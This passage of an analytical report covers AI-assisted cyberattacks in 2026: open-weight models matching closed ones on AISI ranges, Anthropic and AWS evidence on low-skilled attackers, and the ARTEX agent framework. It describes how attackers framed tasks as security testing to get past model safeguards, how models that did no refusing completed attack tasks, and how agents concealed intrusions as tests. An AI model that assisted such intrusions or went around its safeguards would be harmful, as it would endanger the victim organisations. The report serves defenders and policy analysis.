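By the end of the year, an open model had made much of the jump that Kimi K3 had not. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares Moonshot's newer model with one that Anthropic released in June. The tests used three new ranges with stronger security than The Last Ones, including real-time antivirus software. On one of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. A difference of one success in ten could easily be chance, so it is fair to call the models comparable.

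Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is four or five months, depending on the date used. The later date is more relevant for misuse, because Moonshot could still control access until then. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42. The model refused none of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. However, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 solved Zero Energy.

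### When an open model might solve Zero Energy

The lag of four to seven months gives an estimate of when an open model will match the Zero Energy result. GPT-6 Astra was the earlier of the two models that solved the range, so it is the better one to count from. AISI had published other tests of it by 28 September 2026, which makes September a reasonable starting date and puts the match between January and April 2027. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so matching its faster and cheaper attacks would take about two months longer.

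| Measured lag | Open model matches GPT-6 Astra | Open model matches GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2026: 4 to 7 months | January to April 2027 | March to June 2027 |
| Barry: 6 to 7 months | March to April 2027 | May to June 2027 |
| AISI, 2025: 6 to 10 months | March to July 2027 | May to September 2027 |

On any of these estimates, an open model would solve Zero Energy before autumn 2027. It would still have the same favourable conditions, with no one responding to alerts. By then, operators of real networks will also have had time to install newer security updates.

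### Why the lag may not hold

The estimates are based on only a few models, and AISI warned in July that its figure was not a prediction of whether open models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since matched a model from after that jump, which is good evidence that open models can catch up soon after a sudden advance by closed ones. But Zero Energy may require another jump of similar size, and open developers may not keep up again.

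How quickly open models catch up also depends on whether they have to match a closed model's first success or its reliability. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in July, three months after Mythos Preview first did, although Kimi K3's average attempt got little more than halfway. An attacker who targets hundreds of companies may need only an occasional success, so an open model can become dangerous before it is as reliable as the closed one. An attacker with a single target, or with targets that respond to failed attempts, needs a more reliable model and so has to wait longer.

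The lag may also depend on how open developers make progress. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may explain why Kimi K3 was so far behind on exploits. If open developers rely heavily on distillation, they will struggle to copy skills that closed models refuse to demonstrate or that only selected customers can use. Tighter limits on access would then lengthen the lag. If they mostly make progress through their own research, such limits would have little effect on the lag.

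An open developer might also decide not to publish its best model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, but a licence is unlikely to deter someone who is already breaking the law. Keeping the weights private would be much more effective, but the developer would have to decide this before release. Most of the other leading open developers would also have to do the same, since one capable model is enough for anyone who wants to misuse it.

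Attackers could shorten the lag by giving an open model better software or more attempts, or by training it further on hacking. Avery's small evasion model is an example of how much specialist training can do in a narrow area. The strongest open models can be far too large for an ordinary computer (Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters), but people can rent access from companies that host open models, as AISI did for some of its own tests.

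If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind the best closed model can reliably handle tasks about a third to just over half as long. Faster doubling would make that fraction smaller. Defenders with access to the best models would then have a larger advantage, but no more time to use it before attackers had the same tools.

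Open models help defenders too. Hugging Face, an AI company, used open-weight models to fight off an attack in July by OpenAI models under test, though this took considerable effort. A small organisation without access to restricted models may have to rely on the same open models as its attackers. The lag between the strongest models and open ones then gives it little head start beyond the time to install updates and correct its settings.

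## Low-skilled attackers found by Anthropic and Amazon

Anthropic and Amazon have both concluded that AI lets people with little skill carry out attacks that used to require specialists. RAND tested novices and AI agents on prepared challenges that nobody was defending, but most evidence about what unskilled people do to real victims comes from the companies that catch them. Anthropic can see what its users ask Claude to do, and Amazon's security team investigates the attackers it comes across.

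### The ransomware seller

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described someone in the UK who had been selling ransomware on criminal forums since at least January 2025. The seller charged $400 for the ransomware, $800 for a kit that included a console for managing victims, and $1,200 for a tool that hid Windows programs from security software. The seller claimed that the products were "for educational and research use only".

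According to Anthropic, the seller did not appear able to program the encryption, make the ransomware resist analysis, manipulate the inner workings of Windows or fix complex faults without Claude's help. These are the parts of ransomware development that take expertise. Victims have no reason to pay if faulty encryption lets them recover their files for free or leaves the files beyond recovery.

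LockBit's affiliates also did not need to understand the ransomware they used, but the group that supplied it had to. If Anthropic is right, the supplier in this case did not understand the ransomware it sold.

Anthropic inferred this dependence from the seller's use of Claude, which is weaker evidence than watching the seller try to work without it. Professional programmers also ask Claude for code they could write themselves, and Anthropic can't see the problems a user solves elsewhere. The same report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who knew Windows internals well but still relied heavily on Claude to write the code. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign of low skill. A user's questions are a better sign because they can reveal how much the user understands, though judgments based on them can still be wrong.

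It is also unclear whether the ransomware worked in practice. Anthropic considered it capable, but reported no sales figures, victims or ransom payments. The prices don't suggest that AI had made expertise cheaper either, since ExtraHop's 2024 survey had already found tools for bypassing EDR from $300. Anthropic banned the seller's account but did not report what the seller did next. This could have shown whether the seller depended on Claude, because someone who needed it would have had to stop or switch to another model.

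### More than 600 firewalls in 39 days

Amazon had better evidence of what its attacker achieved. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, describes a Russian-speaking individual or small group, probably motivated by money. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, the attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries, or about 15 a day. A firewall controls the traffic between an organisation's network and the internet.

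The firewalls' owners had left administrator login pages open to the internet, with weak passwords and no multi-factor authentication. AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. Information stored in the firewalls then helped the attacker enter the networks behind them. The attacker took over Active Directory at multiple organisations and also targeted backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before encrypting files. AWS did not report that any encryption followed.

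The attacker used AI models from at least two companies. One wrote tools and planned attacks, and another helped when the attacker got stuck inside a network. In one case, the attacker gave a model a complete map of a victim's network, along with working login details, and asked how to reach the remaining systems.

AWS rated the attacker's own technical skill as low to medium. It could examine the work in detail because the attacker had left attack plans, victims' data and the tools' source code on a publicly accessible server. The tools worked but failed in unusual conditions. The attacker's notes recorded repeated failures, often because the victim had installed an update or the targeted flaw did not affect the victim's operating system. AWS concluded that the attacker could run standard tools but could not repair a failed exploit or improvise. When a target was well defended, the attacker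 moved on to an easier one.

These files are better evidence of the attacker's skill than a chatbot conversation, because they record what happened when the attacker tried the model's advice on real networks. The attacker also had little reason to invent failures in private notes. In the terms used for the HSE and Beaumont Hospital, the attacker was capable against organisations that had neglected basic precautions, but usually not against others.

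AI's contribution to this is less clear. Trying common passwords on thousands of devices is an old, easily automated method, so a patient low-skilled attacker might have got into many of the firewalls without a language model. AI probably helped more afterwards, when the attacker had to make sense of hundreds of stolen configuration files and find a way through unfamiliar networks. AWS believes that an operation of this size would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. That is plausible, but AWS had no similar attacker working without AI for comparison.

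The figure of 600 also overstates the number of victims, since some organisations owned several of the firewalls. AWS did not say how many internal networks the attacker entered. AWS could see so much only because the attacker was careless, as were the ARTEX operators who exposed their databases.

### How Anthropic analysed 832 accounts

One seller and one firewall attacker are too few to show how common such people are. The largest public collection of cases is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated checks and human investigators had identified the accounts. Anthropic banned more accounts that year, but the study included only those with enough detail to show which techniques the user had asked about or carried out.

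The team summarised each account's activity and matched the actions to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue, which produced 13,873 observations. An account could appear under several headings.

| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defences by any method | 84.4% |
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
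| Disabling or weakening defences | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to another | 6.5% |

Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) were used to write malware. This share cannot be generalised to all attackers, because accounts used for malware were probably more likely than others to be caught and analysed. Requests for malware are relatively easy to recognise and tend to leave plenty of detail, whereas someone who used Claude only to understand an error message might have gone unnoticed.

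Evasion was the most common purpose, which fits the constant demand for new ways to evade EDR. Attacks on Active Directory were rare, either because few of these users got that far into a network or because those who did used other tools.

### What the accounts show about skill

*What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the least skilled users tried almost as many techniques as the most skilled, averaging about 16 compared with about 20. Anthropic attributes this to AI now carrying out highly technical tasks for users, including work inside a victim's network that used to require expertise.

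Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which combined the threat the user posed, how much Claude contributed to the harm the user wanted, and the actual or potential damage. Technical skill was part of the score, so the team removed it before checking whether more skilled users scored higher on the rest. The correlation was 0.28, which means that differences in skill accounted for only about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the rest of the score.

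This may be because AI has made skill less important, but there are other explanations. Anthropic judged skill from the activity it could see, and frequent mistakes in those ratings would weaken the correlation even if skill mattered a lot. The selection of accounts could also weaken it. A beginner who asked a few questions and gave up would rarely leave enough detail for the analysis, so the beginners who were included were probably the more persistent ones.

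The number of techniques someone tries is also a poor measure of what they can do, since a user can ask Claude about 16 techniques and fail at every one. Before language models, a beginner with Metasploit could also try many techniques without understanding them, and Guru and colleagues had no comparable data from that time. Their analysis is good evidence that people with little skill now attempt a wide range of attacks with AI, but it provides much less evidence about how many of those attacks succeed.

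### What the rising risk scores mean

Anthropic rated 33% of accounts medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Almost all of these must have been medium risk, because under 1% of the 793 accounts in an earlier version of the data were high or critical risk, according to jcmunera.pages.dev, a personal blog.

The team designed the score to stay meaningful when some information was missing. Someone who made working malware could score highly without any known victim, and so could an inexperienced user who produced a dangerous exploit by accident. This makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but a rise in scores does not necessarily mean a rise in successful attacks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed to the increase.

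They see what users asked for as another sign of growing danger. Use of AI to find accounts inside a victim's network rose by 8.9% from the first half of the year to the second, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%. However, they call this shift "subtle", and the most common techniques hardly changed. Throughout the year, people used Claude far more to prepare attacks than to move around inside a network. The change sounds larger in the summary on Anthropic's main website than in the detailed figures.

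Verizon, the American telecoms company, used 11 months of the same data in its annual report on data breaches, but concluded that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect", as quoted by Insurance Journal (2026). TechTarget reports that less than 2.5% of the AI-assisted actions involved uncommon techniques. CGTN (2026) reports that Verizon said rapid progress in AI might make its assessment out of date, and that its data did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

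This is only partly reassuring. Commoditisation usually involves familiar techniques, because somebody has to work out a method before others can easily use it. A company that watches for known attacks and responds quickly may have little new to fear from the people in Anthropic's data, but the owners of the 600 firewalls were vulnerable to a method that defenders had understood for decades.

### Why criminal forums look different

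The best independent check on these findings, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), suggests the opposite. The researchers searched more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI. They analysed 3,203 discussions from the period between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and December 2025, and another 575 for an update that ran to July 2026.

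The researchers found little evidence that AI was helping beginners make up for their lack of skill. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than out of AI, while people who could already program used chatbots to save time. When one forum member explained how to disguise malware with a DeepSeek model, another joked that defenders would need to work only an hour a day against malware like that. The researchers found no serious malware for sale with a built-in language model, and the products advertised as AI-written were fairly trivial.

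Claude became much more popular on the forums from January 2026. Most people used it for ordinary programming, and many newcomers complained that they still needed a lot of expertise to get anything useful out of it. Safeguards on Claude and other models also seemed to help, because members found it increasingly hard to bypass them for long.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join. Closed groups may be more advanced, and someone who has found a profitable method has good reason to keep it quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that a real breakthrough would normally have led to a trade in tools, services or tutorials on the forums. That is a reasonable argument about widespread change, but it does not rule out a few people like Amazon's attacker, who had no need to sell anything.

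The two kinds of evidence are compatible because company reports concentrate on people who got far enough to attract attention, while the forums include many who did not. Up to mid-2026, AI may have greatly helped some persistent attackers with little skill while helping the average beginner little. The RAND trial also suggests why many beginners were disappointed, since chatbots gave its participants far less help than an agent might have.

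### Criticism and Anthropic's reply

Hughes and colleagues consider security companies' reports far from objective, because the companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major phenomenon. AI companies have similar incentives, because a report on dangerous misuse makes the model look powerful and the ban at the end of each case makes the company look vigilant.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code for espionage. According to The Stack, the AI researcher Yann LeCun then accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" in the hope that governments would regulate open models out of existence. Anthropic's possible motive does not make its findings false, and AWS reached a similar conclusion about low-skilled attackers from a criminal's own files.

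Other critics focused on the evidence. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses that let other organisations check whether they have been attacked. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up, how often it had failed and how often people had to step in.

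Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other partners. Klein also told CyberScoop that people had built the software that directed Claude, and that this had been the hardest part of the operation. He estimated that the attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten.

Anthropic has since disclosed more. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, includes indicators of compromise for several cases and much more detail about what happened to the victims. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, many of them linked to European politics, and broke into at least 14. The activist stole between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data and also built a search engine that looked through stolen records for people connected to a political movement.

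Anthropic presents this case as evidence that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. But it does not explain how it determined what the activist could do without Claude, and someone who directed such a large software project may well have been a competent programmer. In another case, two of the attackers were computer science students, one of whom had been an intern at a security company. The report also states that its cases are the most notable rather than typical misuse. These cases are stronger evidence that AI lets one person do the work of a team than that it lets a beginner do the work of an expert.

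Both changes would increase the number of attacks, but saving labour only lets existing attackers reach more victims, while replacing skill lets people attack who could not before. Answers to Easterly's questions about failures and human help would distinguish the two effects, but the published cases contain only some of that information. AWS came closest to providing it because its attacker had kept a record of what went wrong.

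### Misuse that AI companies cannot see

Anthropic's data cover only people who used Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that more sophisticated attackers may choose other providers or open models to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable people are doing. For the same reason, the mix of skills among banned accounts can't be used to work out the mix among all attackers. If skilled attackers are better at staying out of the data, unskilled ones will look more common than they are.

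Even attackers who use monitored services may spread their work across several. The attacker Amazon found did this, so each provider may have seen too little to recognise the whole campaign. For example, a provider might see a request for help with a program that reads configuration files, which is an ordinary request from a network administrator, without knowing where the files came from.

An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own computer has no account for a company to study or ban. As these models catch up with the strongest ones, banned accounts will probably reflect a shrinking share of misuse. Researchers will then depend more on traces in victims' networks and on servers that criminals leave exposed.

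## ARTEX, a free tool that lets a language model run an attack

ARTEX is a free framework for running cyberattacks with AI agents. It appeared in July 2026, and within weeks criminals and state-linked groups were using it against real companies. Many users left their control panels open to the internet, so investigators could read the agents' own records of the attacks. These records contain more information about what happened to victims than the banned accounts that AI companies study.

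### Release, withdrawal and copies

The developer published ARTEX on GitHub, the main website for sharing program code. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) dates the release to August, but the FBI notice it describes gives July. July is more likely, because the FBI estimates that 1,500 to 2,000 GitHub users bookmarked the tool within ten weeks, and it was withdrawn ten weeks after 30 July. According to the FBI, malicious use began in August at the latest.

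The developer, a Chinese security engineer according to Greig, intended ARTEX for authorised testing. On 7 October, CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) linked it to thefts of data from financial firms. The next day the developer complained that malicious users had abused the tool, denied responsibility for their crimes and removed the code from GitHub.

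Anyone who had already downloaded the code could publish it again, and an English translation appeared on GitHub the same day. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports that by 24 November people had made more than 6,900 copies of the translation. Nearly 18,500 had bookmarked it, roughly ten times as many as had bookmarked the original. Copying a project on GitHub takes one click, so these numbers indicate interest more than use. The FBI describes a paid edition, ARTEX PRO, as a commercial version, but The Hacker News lists it among the renamed copies, so it may not come from the original developer.

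New installations rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week after the withdrawal. The withdrawal did not stop the spread, but it did not necessarily cause the increase, because news of the attacks and the English translation would probably have attracted many new users anyway.

The FBI published its first notice about ARTEX on 13 November. After a week of outages at American banks, government networks and Microsoft's Outlook, an FBI official said ARTEX did not appear to be connected to them, according to ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026). The FBI's second notice, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), followed on 5 December. ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI of any kind.) The notice described ARTEX as one example of a broader shift towards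 automated attacks and added law enforcement to the list of targets. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) points out that the second notice names no victims and does not count the incidents. However, CISA had said earlier that week that it had responded to such attacks at federal, state and local bodies.

### What the framework adds to a model

ARTEX runs a model's commands, returns the results and keeps track of the findings. It does not include a model, so the operator has to connect one. The operator then describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agents turn it into commands.

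*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes a main agent that coordinates several others, some of which plan while the rest carry out individual tasks. The agents share a record of facts, findings and goals, and make a new plan when an approach fails. The shared record should help models that lose track of a long plan, as AISI suspected GLM-5.2 did. A framework can therefore make a cheap model more dangerous without improving the model itself, as in the research by Singer and colleagues.

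It also lets one person attack many organisations at the same time. In a campaign that CrowdStrike investigated, the agents issued more than 1,500 commands an hour, while a person can issue around 40 at most. The real gain is smaller, because an expert would need far fewer attempts, but agents can work on dozens of targets through the night.

Metasploit users had to choose a module and judge the result themselves, whereas ARTEX leaves much of this to the model. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui on an AI-run attack against a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the agent for a way in, without suggesting where or how to look. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a common type of website flaw.

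ARTEX has many competitors, including Cairn and PentAGI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) reports that the group had already seen the more advanced attackers start to move from simple prompts to agents in September. *Agentic Attacks* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026), a report from the security company Wiz, found that some attackers had built their own frameworks. It also warns against treating all ARTEX activity as one campaign, because many unrelated people use the tool.

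### Attacks by criminals and unidentified groups

The attacks on South Korean financial firms exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI, which considers the attacks financially motivated. CrowdStrike identified servers and other infrastructure that the attackers used, but not the attackers. Greig reports that ARTEX was also implicated in attacks on Japanese financial institutions, and that the cases caused national scandals in both countries.

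Wiz followed a dozen campaigns that used agentic frameworks and linked one of them to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The attacker sent almost every request through a different internet connection, and used more than 220 addresses against a single target. Wiz connected the incidents through technical traces, including a task counter that kept rising from one victim to the next. These traces are fairly good evidence that the same operator was responsible, but they don't identify the operator, and Wiz was more confident about some victims than others.

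Most of the operator's attempts that Wiz describes failed. One succeeded after the operator obtained a stolen login for a company's private code, and the agents eventually took full control of a group of the company's cloud servers. The operator had tried several unrelated ways into many organisations at once, so it mattered little that any one method rarely worked.

Amazon collected its evidence with decoys, computers that imitate real services to attract attackers. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reports that between 3 October and 5 November the decoys received requests containing the working memory of ARTEX agents. An agent usually sends its notes to the model with each request, so a decoy posing as a model service would receive them. Amazon found several separate groups with links to China. One campaign targeted cryptocurrency exchanges, using live deepfake video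 to get past their identity checks. Amazon describes the activity as cybercrime, and a link to China does not make a group part of the Chinese state.

Other criminals used ARTEX to steal the signing certificates for iPhone apps. TechRadar's *AntiFox AI agents hijacked by hackers to carry out theft* describes attackers using a modified copy of the tool to hunt for passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud. Stolen logins are useful to almost any criminal, which probably explains why so many of these campaigns targeted them.

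The October attack on the European Commission is the least well documented. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes only that ARTEX was "reportedly" behind it. This is not enough evidence to confirm that ARTEX was used, or to attribute the attack to criminals or a state.

### Attacks linked to the Chinese state

In October, attackers used ARTEX against customers of the cloud backup service run by ConnectWise, which makes software for managing companies' IT systems. A supplier like this is an attractive target because breaking into it can give attackers a way into many other companies.

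The FBI wrote in its notice of 13 November that the attack had "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems. When JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduced the notice six days later, the same sentence had "attempted sign-ins" instead. The FBI had apparently corrected the notice, so 2,250 is probably the number of systems the attackers tried to enter. This fits *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026), which reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to only some of them.

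Microsoft attributed the ConnectWise attack to Storm-0940, a group it links to the Chinese state. Wiz also describes the group as aligned with the Chinese state, and reports that the group tried to use ARTEX to break into other software suppliers. But Wiz uses Microsoft's name for the group, so it may be relying on Microsoft's attribution rather than confirming it.

The most detailed case is in CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). VAPOR PANDA is CrowdStrike's name for a China-linked group active since 2021. It targeted more than 200 organisations in an 11-day campaign that began on 17 October. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries and a break-in at a Middle Eastern interior ministry. A single set of instructions covered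 19 American organisations, in fields from pharmaceuticals to nuclear energy.

CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, less than 5% of the targets. It also saw the agents guess passwords or search for logins at 12 or more others. Trent cites comments to the press that roughly 70% of targets showed confirmed or moderately convincing signs of intrusion. Most of those cases must be unconfirmed, so nine is the safer number, though it is probably too low.

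The group's ARTEX server was at times exposed to the internet, so CrowdStrike could recover records of the agents' work. The operator wrote instructions in Chinese, with timestamps in China's time zone and Chinese hackers' slang for CrowdStrike's own product. These clues suggest a Chinese-speaking operator but don't show a link to a government. The targeting of foreign ministries makes espionage more plausible than ordinary crime. Only CrowdStrike has attributed the activity to this particular group, and Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike nor the main press report on the case cited confirmation from a government or a victim.

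The records also show that the agents did most of the work, but the operator stepped in at important points, for example to request a particular type of malware or the passwords of network administrators. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for computers without CrowdStrike's EDR, where they would not need a new way to get past it.

CrowdStrike thinks the group adopted ARTEX to break into more networks faster rather than for a new kind of mission, according to KIberblick's *ARTEX* (2026). The case is therefore strong evidence that AI reduces the work of experienced attackers, but it provides little evidence about how AI affects beginners.

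### Why operators chose cheap models

ARTEX works with models from many companies, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. On the servers that investigators examined, Chinese models were the most common, mainly DeepSeek's smaller, cheaper "Flash" models. According to the FBI, these were common because they were capable enough, cost little, and had no noticeable safeguards when the operator presented the work as security testing. VAPOR PANDA also relied mainly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

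Loui says attackers use older models whose safeguards are easy to overcome. This suggests that limits on access to the strongest models did little to prevent the attacks of autumn 2026, because the attackers mostly exploited weaknesses that did not require such models. The limits may still have prevented more difficult attacks, which would not appear in these records.

Price matters because agents process so much text. In one of VAPOR PANDA's intrusions, planning alone used about 1.4 billion input tokens. The criminals who stole iPhone certificates paid roughly $700 to $1,500 for 36 billion tokens. At the same average price, the planning would have cost about $27 to $58. This estimate is rough because VAPOR PANDA's second model may have been more expensive, but it shows that even a very wasteful agent can be affordable.

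Some attackers did not pay for the AI models they used. Amazon found a large operation that stole access keys, the codes that connect a company's software to a model and determine who is billed. Amazon called the operation "self-sustaining" because the attackers used the stolen keys to run agents that searched for more keys.

An attacker with enough stolen keys has little reason to make a search efficient. The keys also make the attacker harder to identify, since the AI company sees a legitimate customer's account. Banning that account mainly hurts the victim, although cancelling the key cuts off the attacker. The attacker can therefore continue only while finding new keys faster than their owners cancel the old ones. Amazon's finding does not establish how long that was possible.

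People who do not steal keys can buy access instead. The NCSC found that attackers used the frameworks with cheap open models or with commercial models they accessed through illegal resellers.

### What the console counts measure

An operator controls ARTEX through a console, a web page for setting goals and following the agents' progress. The original version left this page open to the internet by default, and many users never changed this setting. Every version displays the same small icon in the browser, so companies that scan the internet can recognise and count the consoles.

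*ARTEX* (Lake, 2026) reports a count by Censys, one of these scanning companies. The Hacker News describes a later count by the security company Intezer, which used data that a web crawler had collected since June.

| Count | Date or period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,465 | 4 November | Hosts with an exposed console |
| About 815 | 4 November | Distinct deployments among those hosts |
| About 4,200 | Last week of the data, to 24 November | Consoles online, by internet address |
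| 8,427 | 1 June to 24 November | All consoles seen, by internet address |

There were many more hosts than deployments because the same installation can appear in more than one place. The FBI, also drawing on Censys research, gives a figure of over 1,600 for early November. With around a thousand new consoles appearing every week, a few days' difference could explain the gap.

Intezer's total of 8,427 consoles is the least useful figure for estimating how many people were using ARTEX at any one time, because it includes consoles that had already disappeared and counts a console again whenever it moves to a new address. Half of the consoles were reachable for no more than eight days, and only 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more. Some of the short-lived ones probably belonged to people who tried the tool and lost interest, and others to attackers who kept changing addresses.

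The figure of 4,200 is closer to the number in use in late November. If the ratio of hosts to deployments was the same as in Censys's data, 4,200 hosts would correspond to about 2,300 deployments. This estimate is rough because the two companies may have counted differently.

These figures are counts of exposed consoles, not of attackers. Many consoles belong to researchers, or to professional testers who use ARTEX as its developer intended, and Intezer did not estimate how many. An attacker can also run several consoles or share one with others. The counts also omit every console on a private network or behind a firewall. Careful attackers are more likely to hide theirs, so the exposed consoles are not a representative sample.

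The language of the consoles is also only a weak clue to who uses them. Of those with a readable title, about 80% were in Chinese, 19% in English and 1% in Korean. The language shows which version people had installed, and an English speaker may well have installed the Chinese original before the translation appeared.

The counts are better evidence of how fast the tool spread. Even if most of the new users were harmless, thousands of installations appeared within seven weeks of the developer's attempt to withdraw it. These users did not have to write or pay for an agent framework.

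### Whether ARTEX makes beginners dangerous

The FBI wrote that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex operations against many targets at once. Eleven days later, the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) seemed calmer. It reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but found that frameworks such as ARTEX gave the typical attacker "no new capability". The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

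The two agencies were mostly making different comparisons. The NCSC compared the frameworks with what a typical attacker could already do, while the FBI was describing people who could do very little. An attack that is routine for an experienced criminal can be new to a beginner. Both agencies agree that the tools help attackers. The NCSC wrote that the frameworks contributed to "an uplift in capability" because they work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run. The FBI told the public that attackers were using "familiar techniques at machine speed".

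They differ more on how much skill the operator needs, and the FBI's claim on this point is plausible but not well documented. The attack in Argentina took only a simple request to the model, but someone who gives simple instructions may be an expert who has learned that the agent does not need more detail. VAPOR PANDA had years of experience and still left its server exposed, so an open console is weak evidence of low skill. To establish the FBI's claim, investigators would need cases in which an operator who clearly did not understand the attack still succeeded. The RAND retest makes such cases likely, but its targets had no defenders.

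Calling an ARTEX attack "complex" can be misleading, because it may involve thousands of commands and several connected systems while every individual weakness is simple. The FBI notes that the agents are particularly good at finding neglected systems, such as a portal for suppliers or an old service that nobody maintains. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found in minutes. A beginner with ARTEX may therefore be a capable attacker against an organisation with many such oversights, but not against one that has corrected them.

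The NCSC's advice is therefore sound, but harder to follow than it seems. A large organisation may have thousands of systems, and it has to secure all of them, including the ones it has forgotten, because an agent needs to find only one that is vulnerable. Before such tools existed, an organisation could often neglect a few systems without being attacked because nobody had time to look for them. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, made the same point when he said that attackers could now find and exploit previously tolerated weaknesses at scale.

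The agencies agree that the tools are noisy. The agents try passwords, create test accounts and probe every system they can reach, and they often label their own activity as a security test. An organisation that watches its network should notice this easily. But the FBI reports that some intrusions went from first targeting a victim to gaining privileged access in under three hours, which leaves staff little time to respond to an alert. The FBI therefore recommends that organisations cancel stolen logins and isolate affected computers automatically, and have staff review these actions afterwards.

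This gives defenders an advantage for now, but the NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more emphasis on stealth. Agents don't have to be easy to detect, and an operator could accept a slower attack to avoid attention. David Chismon, who co-wrote the NCSC's post, has also said that AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet reliable enough.

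The NCSC's findings also describe attacks with the models in use in autumn 2026, most of them cheap and some already old. About a week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that progress in the strongest models changed the risk for all organisations. ARTEX users can change the model and keep the framework. ARTEX already works with Moonshot's Kimi models, and the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, became public in November. If attackers switch to models of that strength, good practice will still stop the simple attacks that the NCSC saw, but beginners may also succeed against organisations that have the basics in place.

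## How the techniques spread, compared across the cases

A hacking technique can spread beyond specialists when someone publishes it, builds it into a tool or sells it, when a language model learns it in training, or when an AI agent carries it out. An intruder who abuses a company's certificate service may benefit from several of these routes at once. Researchers published the method in 2021, free tools apply it, and a model trained on the explanations can suggest the next step. The routes differ in what they pass on, how much another copy costs and how much the recipient still has to know.

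### What each route passes on

When a technique is published, people can copy the explanation for free, but they still have to turn it into a working attack. Schroeder and Christensen's paper saved other professionals months of work on certificates, but a reader who had never managed a company's user accounts would have struggled to use it.

People who download a tool get the finished procedure. Someone skilled has to write the first version and keep it working, but each further download takes almost no effort. Users don't need to understand the technique, only to recognise where it applies and whether it has worked. The Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in 2025 built its own software to direct the model. By September 2026, Anthropic had found criminals and a lone activist working in much the same way, some of them with free frameworks.

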